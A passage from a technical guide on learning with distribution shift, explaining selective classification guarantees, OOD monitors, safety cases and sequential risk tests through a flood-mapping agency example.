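The domain-adaptation bound covers a model that has to answer everywhere. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the learner decline some inputs. They call their framework PQ learning, after the distribution $P$ of the training inputs and the distribution $Q$ of the new ones. The learner gets labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled ones from $Q$, and it returns a classifier and a selector. With high probability, the two must satisfy

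$$P_P(\text{flagged})+P_Q(\text{accepted and wrong})\le\varepsilon$$

The guarantee holds for every pair of distributions, so $Q$ may contain inputs that never occur under $P$. But it requires that one fixed rule give the right answer for every input, and that this rule belong to a known class with finite VC dimension.

The learner needs both the ability to abstain and the unlabelled data. If every training image shows the same river, the data can't determine the answer for a desert, so the learner must be able to abstain. And if the selector is fixed before deployment, someone who finds one input that the selector accepts and the model gets wrong can submit it a thousand times. Each copy looks normal on its own, but the learner can detect the unusual cluster if it examines the new inputs together.

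Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Search for a rival in the same class that agrees with it on the training data but often disagrees with it on the accepted new inputs.
3. Flag every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such rival remains.

Suppose the flood classifier, trained on flat plains, has learned that smooth brown areas are flooded. A rival classifier might treat them as flooded only on flat ground. The two agree on the plains but disagree in the sloping valleys below a volcano, so the selector flags smooth brown areas there.

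The proof relies on the correct rule being a possible rival. If the classifier were wrong on many accepted inputs, the correct rule would match it on the training data but give different answers on those inputs, and the search would not have stopped. The argument does not use distance, so an input far from the training data can be safe if all the rivals that fit that data classify it the same way.

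Like conformal risk control, the guarantee does not limit selective risk. It limits how often the selector flags inputs from the old distribution but not from the new one, where it may flag almost everything if the two distributions barely overlap. The guarantee also needs more data than ordinary learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with a VC dimension of 100 and a million examples, the error is on the order of 1%, compared with 0.01% without a shift.

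Imperfect labels weaken it further. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove the sharpest known bound for this case. If the selector may flag at most a share $\eta$ of the old data, the share of new inputs that are accepted and wrong is at most

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}+\frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\lambda_{\text{old}}+\min_{f}\mathrm{err}_{\text{old}}(f)\Big)+\varepsilon$$

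where $\lambda_{\text{old}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ are the two parts of the joint error. If all three errors are 1% and $\eta$ is 5%, the bound is 41% plus $\varepsilon$. Allowing 20% false alarms brings it down to 11%.

### Accepting or refusing a whole population

Rejectron has to find the best-fitting classifier again and again, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, look for faster algorithms by letting the learner refuse the new population as a whole. Their framework makes two promises:

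- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its classifier has a low error on the new population.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs have not changed, the learner almost always accepts.

Without the completeness requirement, a learner could be sound by always refusing. When no single rule fits both populations, a sound learner may still have an error proportional to $\lambda$, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this error.

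The basic test compares averages of the features, and of products of several features, between the training inputs and the new inputs. If these averages differ too much, the learner refuses to answer. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its answer. This works for linear classifiers, decision trees and some other simple classes if the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, but the new inputs may follow any distribution.

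Refusing whole populations is in general no easier than flagging individual inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any learner that refuses whole populations into one that flags individual inputs. A refusal is evidence that the new inputs differ from the training inputs, so the method uses refusals to divide the input space into regions and flags those that contain almost only new inputs. The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about the training inputs, even linear classifiers are hard to learn in this framework, because an efficient method would solve a long-standing problem that theorists widely believe to be intractable.

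A more encouraging result of theirs is that if the learner can obtain labels for inputs of its choice before deployment, it can learn linear classifiers efficiently and flag individual new inputs, with no assumptions about either distribution.

### Neural networks, and why foundation models remain out of reach

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends testable learning to neural networks that predict numbers. The network's activation functions must have a limited slope, and the training inputs must not produce extreme values too often. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if the training inputs are suitably bounded and the network has one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which squash any number into a fixed range.

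Deeper networks are much slower. For general activation functions with a slope of at most 1, the proved running time contains the factor

$$2^{\,k\sqrt{k}\,2^{t-1}/\varepsilon}$$

up to constants and logarithms in the exponent, where $k$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer and $t$ is the depth. With 100 units, a depth of 3 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent is 40,000. This is an upper limit, so a faster algorithm may exist, but the theorem offers no practical method even for such a small network.

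The certificate also applies to a different model from the one the agency uses. The algorithm of Chandrasekaran and colleagues fits its own predictor and guarantees that this predictor does nearly as well as the best network in the class, with an allowance for the joint error. The agency would have to replace its flood model to benefit from this guarantee.

Goldwasser and colleagues come closer with an unsupervised version of Rejectron that works alongside any separately trained classifier. It looks for pairs of alternative classifiers that agree on the old inputs but disagree on the new ones. But if these alternatives are networks with billions of weights, their VC dimension far exceeds the number of labelled floods, so the guarantee is vacuous.

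The agency could try to apply the theory only to the last step by freezing the encoder, treating the embedding as the input and using a linear classifier. Linear classifiers on 512 numbers have a VC dimension of 513, so an error of 5% needs about 205,000 examples, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The faster algorithms would also need the embeddings to have a suitable distribution, which no encoder guarantees. A nearly linear rule would also have to give the right answers in both the old and the new region. If a mudflow and a muddy river share an embedding, no such rule exists, so feature collapse makes $\lambda$ large.

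### Estimating the best selector from mixed data

The ideal score of Franc and colleagues is the conditional risk $r(x)$ plus a multiple of the likelihood ratio $g(x)$, which cannot be estimated from ID data alone. Their method, POSCOD, estimates $g(x)$ from unlabelled deployment images, of which an unknown share $\pi$ is OOD.

The first step is to train a classifier that tells deployment images from ID images. With equally many of both, let $o(x)$ be the odds that image $x$ comes from deployment. Since a share $1-\pi$ of the deployment images is ID,

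$$o(x)=(1-\pi)+\pi\,g(x),\qquad g(x)=\frac{o(x)-(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

If 20% of deployment images are OOD, an image of a possible mudflow with odds of 1.2 has a likelihood ratio of 2, and an image of an ordinary river with odds of 0.82 has a likelihood ratio of 0.1.

The share $\pi$ can be estimated because the odds never fall below $1-\pi$. They approach this limit for kinds of images that are common in the ID data but almost absent from the OOD data. Without such images, the method cannot separate the two parts of the mixture. POSCOD therefore gives the classifier a formula with an adjustable lower limit on the odds. The formula is exact if the ID and OOD features are both Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. Otherwise, the developer has to check how well it fits.

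In a 2024 test on ImageNet, half of the unlabelled images were OOD. On the harder dataset, POSCOD had a combined risk of 6.4%, compared with 6.1% with a clean OOD sample. On four other datasets, it did slightly better than the version with clean examples. Labels identifying OOD images therefore added very little in this experiment.

A flood service may see far fewer OOD images. If only 1% are OOD, the odds are 1.01 for the mudflow and 0.991 for the river, so a small error in the classifier can reverse their order. Franc and colleagues report good results for a wide range of OOD shares, but the agency should test the method at its own share. The selector also depends on the OOD inputs in the deployment sample, so a different kind of event next month would require a new estimate. POSCOD improves the ranking but does not extend the guarantee, because it has no bound on the error of its estimate.

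### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement methods turn the idea behind Rejectron into a practical test. They measure how easily training can make a model contradict its own predictions on new data while it stays accurate on old data. If this is easy, the old data do little to determine the answers on the new data. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes three such methods. Detectron (2023) trains a small group of models to disagree in this way and bases its test on their disagreement rate on the new batch. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) add error bounds, and D3M (2025) is a Bayesian test with guarantees on false alarms and detections.

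A model's error is its rate of disagreement with the truth, so its error on new data equals its error on old data plus the increase in that disagreement. Suppose a search finds a rival classifier that disagrees with the flood classifier on 4% of old images and 19% of new ones, an increase of 15 percentage points. If the flood classifier's disagreement with the truth increases by no more than this, and its old error was 3%, its new error is at most 18%. The bound has no separate joint-error term, but it depends on that assumption. The assumption fails in the peat example because the images do not change, so disagreement with any rival stays the same while disagreement with the truth increases.

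Nguyen and colleagues developed a disagreement test called CALD for tabular foundation models. These models have learned from millions of synthetic tables. A user supplies a table of labelled cases and some new rows, and the model predicts the missing labels without any further training. Earlier disagreement methods start from a classifier trained for one task, which does not exist here. CALD instead makes temporary changes to the decoder, the last part of the network:

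1. Set aside some labelled ID cases as an anchor.
2. Record the model's predictions on a batch of new cases.
3. Train the decoder for a few steps to be right on the anchor and to contradict its recorded predictions on the batch.
4. Measure the remaining loss on the anchor.
5. Raise an alarm if this loss is lower than for most batches known to be ID.

A low loss is suspicious because it suggests that the batch is very different from the anchor, which lets the decoder contradict the predictions on the batch without damaging its answers on the anchor. When the two are similar, contradicting the predictions on the batch does damage those answers, and the anchor loss stays high.

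With $K$ ID batches for calibration and a test level of $\alpha$, the probability of a false alarm on an ID batch is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{1}{K+1}$$

For $\alpha=5\%$ and $K=50$, this is about 7%. The proof uses exchangeability and requires the developer to fix all settings in advance. Nguyen and colleagues used known OOD data to choose the learning rate for each dataset in their main results, so the guarantee does not cover those results. They report that a fixed learning rate performed about as well on average and kept false alarms close to the bound.

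They tested CALD on 14 datasets. Seven were ordinary tables, and seven consisted of images or texts that pretrained encoders had turned into embeddings. Accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points on seven of the 14, which they counted as harmful shifts, and they counted the other seven as benign. Averaging their reported rates over each group gives:

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
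|---|---|---|
| CALD on the model TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD on the model TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| The model's highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86% | 14% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |

The two distance scores raised alarms on most benign shifts, so they mainly detected that the data had changed. CALD was better at ignoring harmless changes, but its results differed greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. With TabICL, it raised no alarms on the benign batches of one income dataset but raised one on every batch from a bank's marketing campaign. The model's ordinary confidence did almost as well as the better version of CALD, so a developer should consider it before adding a more complicated monitor.

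CALD has no comparable guarantee that it will catch a harmful shift. Its separation theorem shows that the anchor loss is lower on average for OOD batches if the shift is severe enough. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the required condition on ten benchmarks, and it held on none. When they measured the conflict between the two training goals directly, it was stronger for ID batches than for OOD batches on nine of the ten, as the proof's main idea predicts. This supports their explanation of why CALD works, but the agency could not derive a missed-alarm rate from it.

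Any monitor that looks only at features will sometimes raise a false alarm. If the correct label for each input stays the same, a model's accuracy changes only when the share of inputs in the region where it makes mistakes changes. Suppose the flood model is right on rivers and lakes but wrong on peat. A season with more lakes and fewer rivers changes the images considerably but not the error rate, while a small increase in peat raises the error rate. Without labels from the new season, the agency has to rely on its old maps to identify where the model makes mistakes.

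## Putting the justification together and keeping it valid

The agency now has a calibrated threshold, test results for several kinds of shift and a list of assumptions about the coming floods. To justify sending maps straight to the planners, it has to combine these into a safety case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a safety case as documented evidence with a structured chain of arguments. The operator must get it approved before deployment and maintain it for as long as the system runs.

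### From separate rates to one risk

In this calculation, an image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the population that supplied the calibration maps, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Suppose the selector accepts 95% of ID images, and 2% of the resulting maps fail. It also accepts 20% of OOD images, and 60% of those maps fail. If a share $\pi$ of all incoming images is OOD, the selective risk is

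$$r(\pi)=\frac{(1-\pi)\times0.95\times0.02+\pi\times0.20\times0.60}{(1-\pi)\times0.95+\pi\times0.20}$$

With 1% OOD images, this is 0.0200/0.9425, or about 2.1%. With 30%, it is 0.0493/0.725, or about 6.8%. One large storm in an unusual region can therefore more than triple the planners' risk, even though the score, the threshold and the flood model stay the same.

Calibration can supply guarantees for the two ID rates. The agency can measure the two OOD rates, but only for the kinds of event it has examples of. The agency has to assume a value for $\pi$, because past data cannot determine what will happen next season.

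The measured rates are also uncertain. Suppose the ID rates come from 421 calibration maps, each from a different flood. The selector accepted 400 of them, and 8 of those failed. The OOD rates come from 50 separate events, of which the selector accepted 10, and 6 of those failed. The 95% upper confidence bounds are 3.6% for the ID failure rate, 32% for the OOD acceptance rate and 85% for the OOD failure rate. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so all three hold with at least 85% confidence.

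| Share of OOD images | Coverage | Selective risk, measured rates | Selective risk, upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.3% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 6.8% | 13.9% |

If the planners' limit is 5%, the measured rates stay within it until about 21% of images are OOD, but the upper bounds stay within it only until about 5% of images are OOD.

On a day with 200 images, the analyst's queue also grows from about 12 maps to 55 as the share of OOD images rises from 1% to 30%. A sudden rise is a useful warning that needs no labels, but it also tempts the agency to loosen the threshold just when the risk is highest. A steady queue is weaker evidence that the images haven't changed, because if the selector accepted 95% of the new images, as it does with ID images, the queue would stay the same however many of them arrived.

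### The written argument

The agency might claim, "During the coming season, with the current sensor, encoder and flood model, at most 5% of the maps that reach planners without review will have an F1 score below 0.6. This is an average and does not cover any single map." The argument for this claim has seven steps.

| Step | Status | Evidence | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maps with an F1 score of 0.6 or more are good enough for planners | assumed | planners' review of past maps | change the definition and recalibrate |
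| 2. The season's ID floods come from the same population as the calibration floods | assumed | records of where, when and how the agency collected them | send the affected regions to the analyst |
| 3. At most 3.6% of accepted ID maps fail | proved, given step 2 | 8 failures in 400 maps from separate floods | tighten the threshold |
| 4. The selector accepts at most 32% of OOD images of the tested kinds, and at most 85% of those maps fail | measured | 50 events | flag every image of the kind that gets through |
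| 5. Untested kinds of OOD image are no worse | assumed | expert comparison with the tested kinds | send the new kind to the analyst |
| 6. At most 4% of images are OOD | assumed | past seasons, disaster alerts, queue length | review all maps from the affected area |
| 7. At most 5% of maps that skip review fail | proved, given steps 2 to 6 | the risk formula gives 4.7% | stop accepting maps automatically |

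The largest remaining gap is in steps 5 and 6. A burst dam may be unlike any of the 50 test events, and more OOD maps than expected may arrive at once. More calibration maps of ordinary floods cannot close this gap, but the agency can reduce the harm by sending every image to the analyst when a dam operator reports a breach, and by requiring planners to confirm a map with a second source before sending a boat.

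As in the error test, step 4 needs separate results for each kind of event. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked simple image properties such as brightness and saturation. It rejected nearly every image with added Gaussian noise, but under medium frosted-glass blur it accepted 85% of the images the runway model got wrong.

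The last column of the table needs as much care as the evidence. Hodge and colleagues call for an update strategy that specifies the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact and how to fix the cause. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes such a response. When SMIRK's OOD monitor finds an input outside the expected conditions, the response can keep the model's output from directly influencing the vehicle. The review also describes pipelines in which operational monitoring triggers a new safety evaluation.

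Public reviews of deployed distance-based selectors are hard to find, but an open US investigation concerns a related problem. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the website Electrek, describes an inquiry by the road safety regulator NHTSA into Tesla's driving software. The inquiry covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the degraded-performance warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. The report gives no finding on whether that change contributed to any crash. But a safety case that relies on people reacting to a warning needs new evidence whenever that warning becomes less noticeable.

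### Testing for a rise in risk

Once the season begins, the agency wants to know whether the failure rate among accepted maps has risen above 5%. Testing each month's maps separately at the 5% significance level would cause too many false alarms. Even if the true failure rate never exceeds the limit, 12 independent tests have up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that stays valid however often the user checks the results. It computes an upper bound on the model's risk before deployment, then keeps updating a lower bound on its average risk since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If the risk has not risen by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most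 $\delta$. The losses must have a known maximum and the cases must be independent, but the population may drift.

A bet against the claim shows how such a test can work. Start with a capital of 1. For each randomly audited map, multiply the capital by 4 if the map failed and by 16/19 if it was good. At a failure rate of exactly 5%, the average factor is

$$0.05\times4+0.95\times\tfrac{16}{19}=1$$

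At lower failure rates the expected factor is below 1, so the capital does not tend to grow while the claim is true. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. If the failure rate jumps to 20%, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 21 audited maps. A rise to 10% requires more cautious factors, such as 2 and 18/19, and takes about 145 maps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay is shorter for larger increases in loss.

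Delayed labels add to the time it takes to notice a rise in errors. Suppose the agency audits five accepted maps a day and learns whether they were correct 60 days later. It would notice a rise in the error rate to 10% after about 89 days. By then, planners would have received nearly 17,000 unreviewed maps, about 1,700 of them wrong. The first labels to arrive may also come from places that are easy to reach, so the agency should track which audits are still open and not treat early results as a random sample.

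*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to get more out of each label. Suppose this model estimates a failure rate of 6% on unaudited maps. On the audited maps it estimates 5%, but the true rate is 8%. Adding this difference of 3 percentage points to the 6% gives a corrected estimate of 9%. The correction removes the second model's bias on average, however inaccurate that model is, provided that the audited maps are random draws from current data.

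In their test on a question-answering language model, one labelled case arrived per step, and the risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a method that used only the labelled cases. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would delay the alarm. In one of their image tests, a method that used no labels failed to raise an alarm.

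### Faster alarms without labels

A conformal test martingale applies the same kind of bet to conformal p-values. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) raise an alarm when the capital reaches 100, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

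They tried this on models trained to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the data to red wines. A martingale that used the distance to the nearest training example needed a median of 29 red wines to raise an alarm, while the fastest one that used prediction errors needed 55. The distance version requires no labels, so the agency could run it from the first day, but like other distance monitors it detects change rather than harm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) also distinguishes testing whether one case is unusual from testing whether the whole stream has changed, and presents software for both.

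A long quiet period makes these tests slower to raise an alarm. In the first flood bet, one failure in 50 audited maps reduces the capital to about 0.0009, and the capital has to recover from there before the test can raise an alarm. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use procedures that compare the capital with its own earlier values. These procedures give a weaker guarantee. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms will eventually occur, but the average wait for the first one is at least 1,000 cases.

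*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines two martingales to distinguish between causes. One uses only the inputs, and the other also uses the labels and adapts to mild covariate shift by reweighting the calibration data. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting. If only the second does, the right answers for similar inputs have probably changed, as when wet peat replaces water in the flood example. On medical spending data, *WATCH* detected such a change after 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. However, *WATCH* tests whether its model of the data still holds and does not directly test whether the loss has passed a limit.

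If the images trigger an alarm, the agency could temporarily tighten the threshold and audit more maps. It could then wait for labels before deciding whether to retrain the flood model.

### Auditing the maps that nobody checked

An analyst who checks only flagged maps can't learn how many failures the selector misses. Suppose the selector flags 100 of 1,000 maps, and the analyst finds that 60 of them failed. The other 900, which the analyst never checks, might contain 9 failures or 270, so selective risk could be 1% or 30%.

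The agency therefore has to audit a random sample of accepted maps, preferably with auditors who determine the flooded area without first seeing the model's answer. It can audit doubtful maps more often if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 800 accepted maps lie well below the threshold and 100 lie close to it. The agency audits 5% of the first group and finds one failure, and it audits 40% of the second and finds six. The estimated number of failures is

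$$\frac{1}{0.05}+\frac{6}{0.40}=35$$

The corrected estimate is that 3.9% of the 900 accepted maps are failures. Dividing the seven failures by the 80 audits would give 8.8%, which is far too high. The correction works only if every accepted map has a known, non-zero chance of being audited.

These audits also matter for recalibration. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues recommend recalibrating periodically with newly labelled data. If those labels came only from flagged maps, the agency would recalibrate without any evidence about the maps the selector accepts.

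### After an update

What the agency has to redo depends on what changed.

| Change | Reference embeddings | Existing calibration images | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New encoder | recompute all | run again through the new system | recalibrate |
| New flood model, same encoder | keep | run again and count failures anew | recalibrate for selective risk |
| New sensor | check against images from the new sensor | replace or supplement with images from the new sensor | recalibrate |
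| New region | keep | add floods from the region | recalibrate, or send the region to the analyst |

Updating the encoder does not necessarily require new labels. The agency can run its stored calibration images through the new system, because the true extent of those past floods has not changed. But it must make sure the developer did not train the new model on those images. If the agency compares ten candidate updates on the same calibration maps and keeps the best, it also has to correct for ten attempts, as it would if it had tried ten thresholds.

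A new sensor is harder to handle because the stored images do not show what the new instrument would have recorded. Until the agency has enough new images with known outcomes, it should send every map from that sensor to the analyst. The agency also needs to restart the sequential tests after an update, using a new estimate of the normal risk.

### Common faults and how to spot them

**Tuning on the test data.** A developer may choose the threshold, encoder layer or formula using the same OOD data that appear in the results. A reviewer should suspect this if the settings differ between test datasets or if the report lists no separate validation data. The developer can address this by freezing the settings and then testing on a kind of event that was not used to choose them.

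**Confusing the reference populations** often leads people to write "in-distribution" without saying which data they mean. The foundation model in *SHRUG-FM* was pretrained on data from 250,000 locations worldwide, but the burn-scar images for fitting and testing the selector came only from the United States. A burn scar in Australia could be close to the pretraining data and still lie outside the population that a guarantee calibrated on those images would cover. Stated operating conditions may also fail to match the training data. When Dario and colleagues checked their training set against the flight positions and angles for which they had designed the system, only 64% of the images fell within them.

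A justification is incomplete if it cites a theorem without testing or arguing for the theorem's assumptions. Sometimes the published theorem is also wrong. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the first four versions of their paper omitted a necessary condition on how new data may depend on the order of earlier data. They found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. The condition holds in their main application, so their experiments are unaffected, but a developer who had applied the original theorem more widely would have no valid guarantee. A reviewer should therefore ask which version the developer used.

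One fault is treating an average as a promise about a single case. A sentence such as "this map is 95% reliable" is usually a sign of it. Pham Cong and colleagues avoid it by stating that their guarantee does not certify any individual correction. Hodge and colleagues criticise the related habit of treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A system that is right 99% of the time can still cause a serious accident in the remaining 1%.

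A vendor could overstate the benefit of monitors by quoting only the drop in the share of all images that are both accepted and wrong. With all three of their monitors together, Dario and colleagues reduced this share from 20.2% to 10.5%. But the monitors also rejected images the model got right, which made up 31.1% of the total. Only 59.2% of images were accepted, so the selective risk, the error rate among accepted images, was 10.5/59.2, or 17.7%. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have left it at 20.2%. Dario and colleagues report the lost correct predictions openly and conclude that the monitors keep too few images for safety-critical use.

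A vendor may supply a distance score without the embeddings, cluster centres or a description of the pretraining data. The agency then cannot recompute the score, find gaps in the reference data or check whether that data included the agency's own test images. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues suggest that developers distribute the cluster centres and summary statistics with the model. If the vendor refuses, the agency can still calibrate the score as a black box on its own labelled floods, as long as the vendor cannot change the score without notice. It can also build a second distance score from its own images, whose origin it knows.
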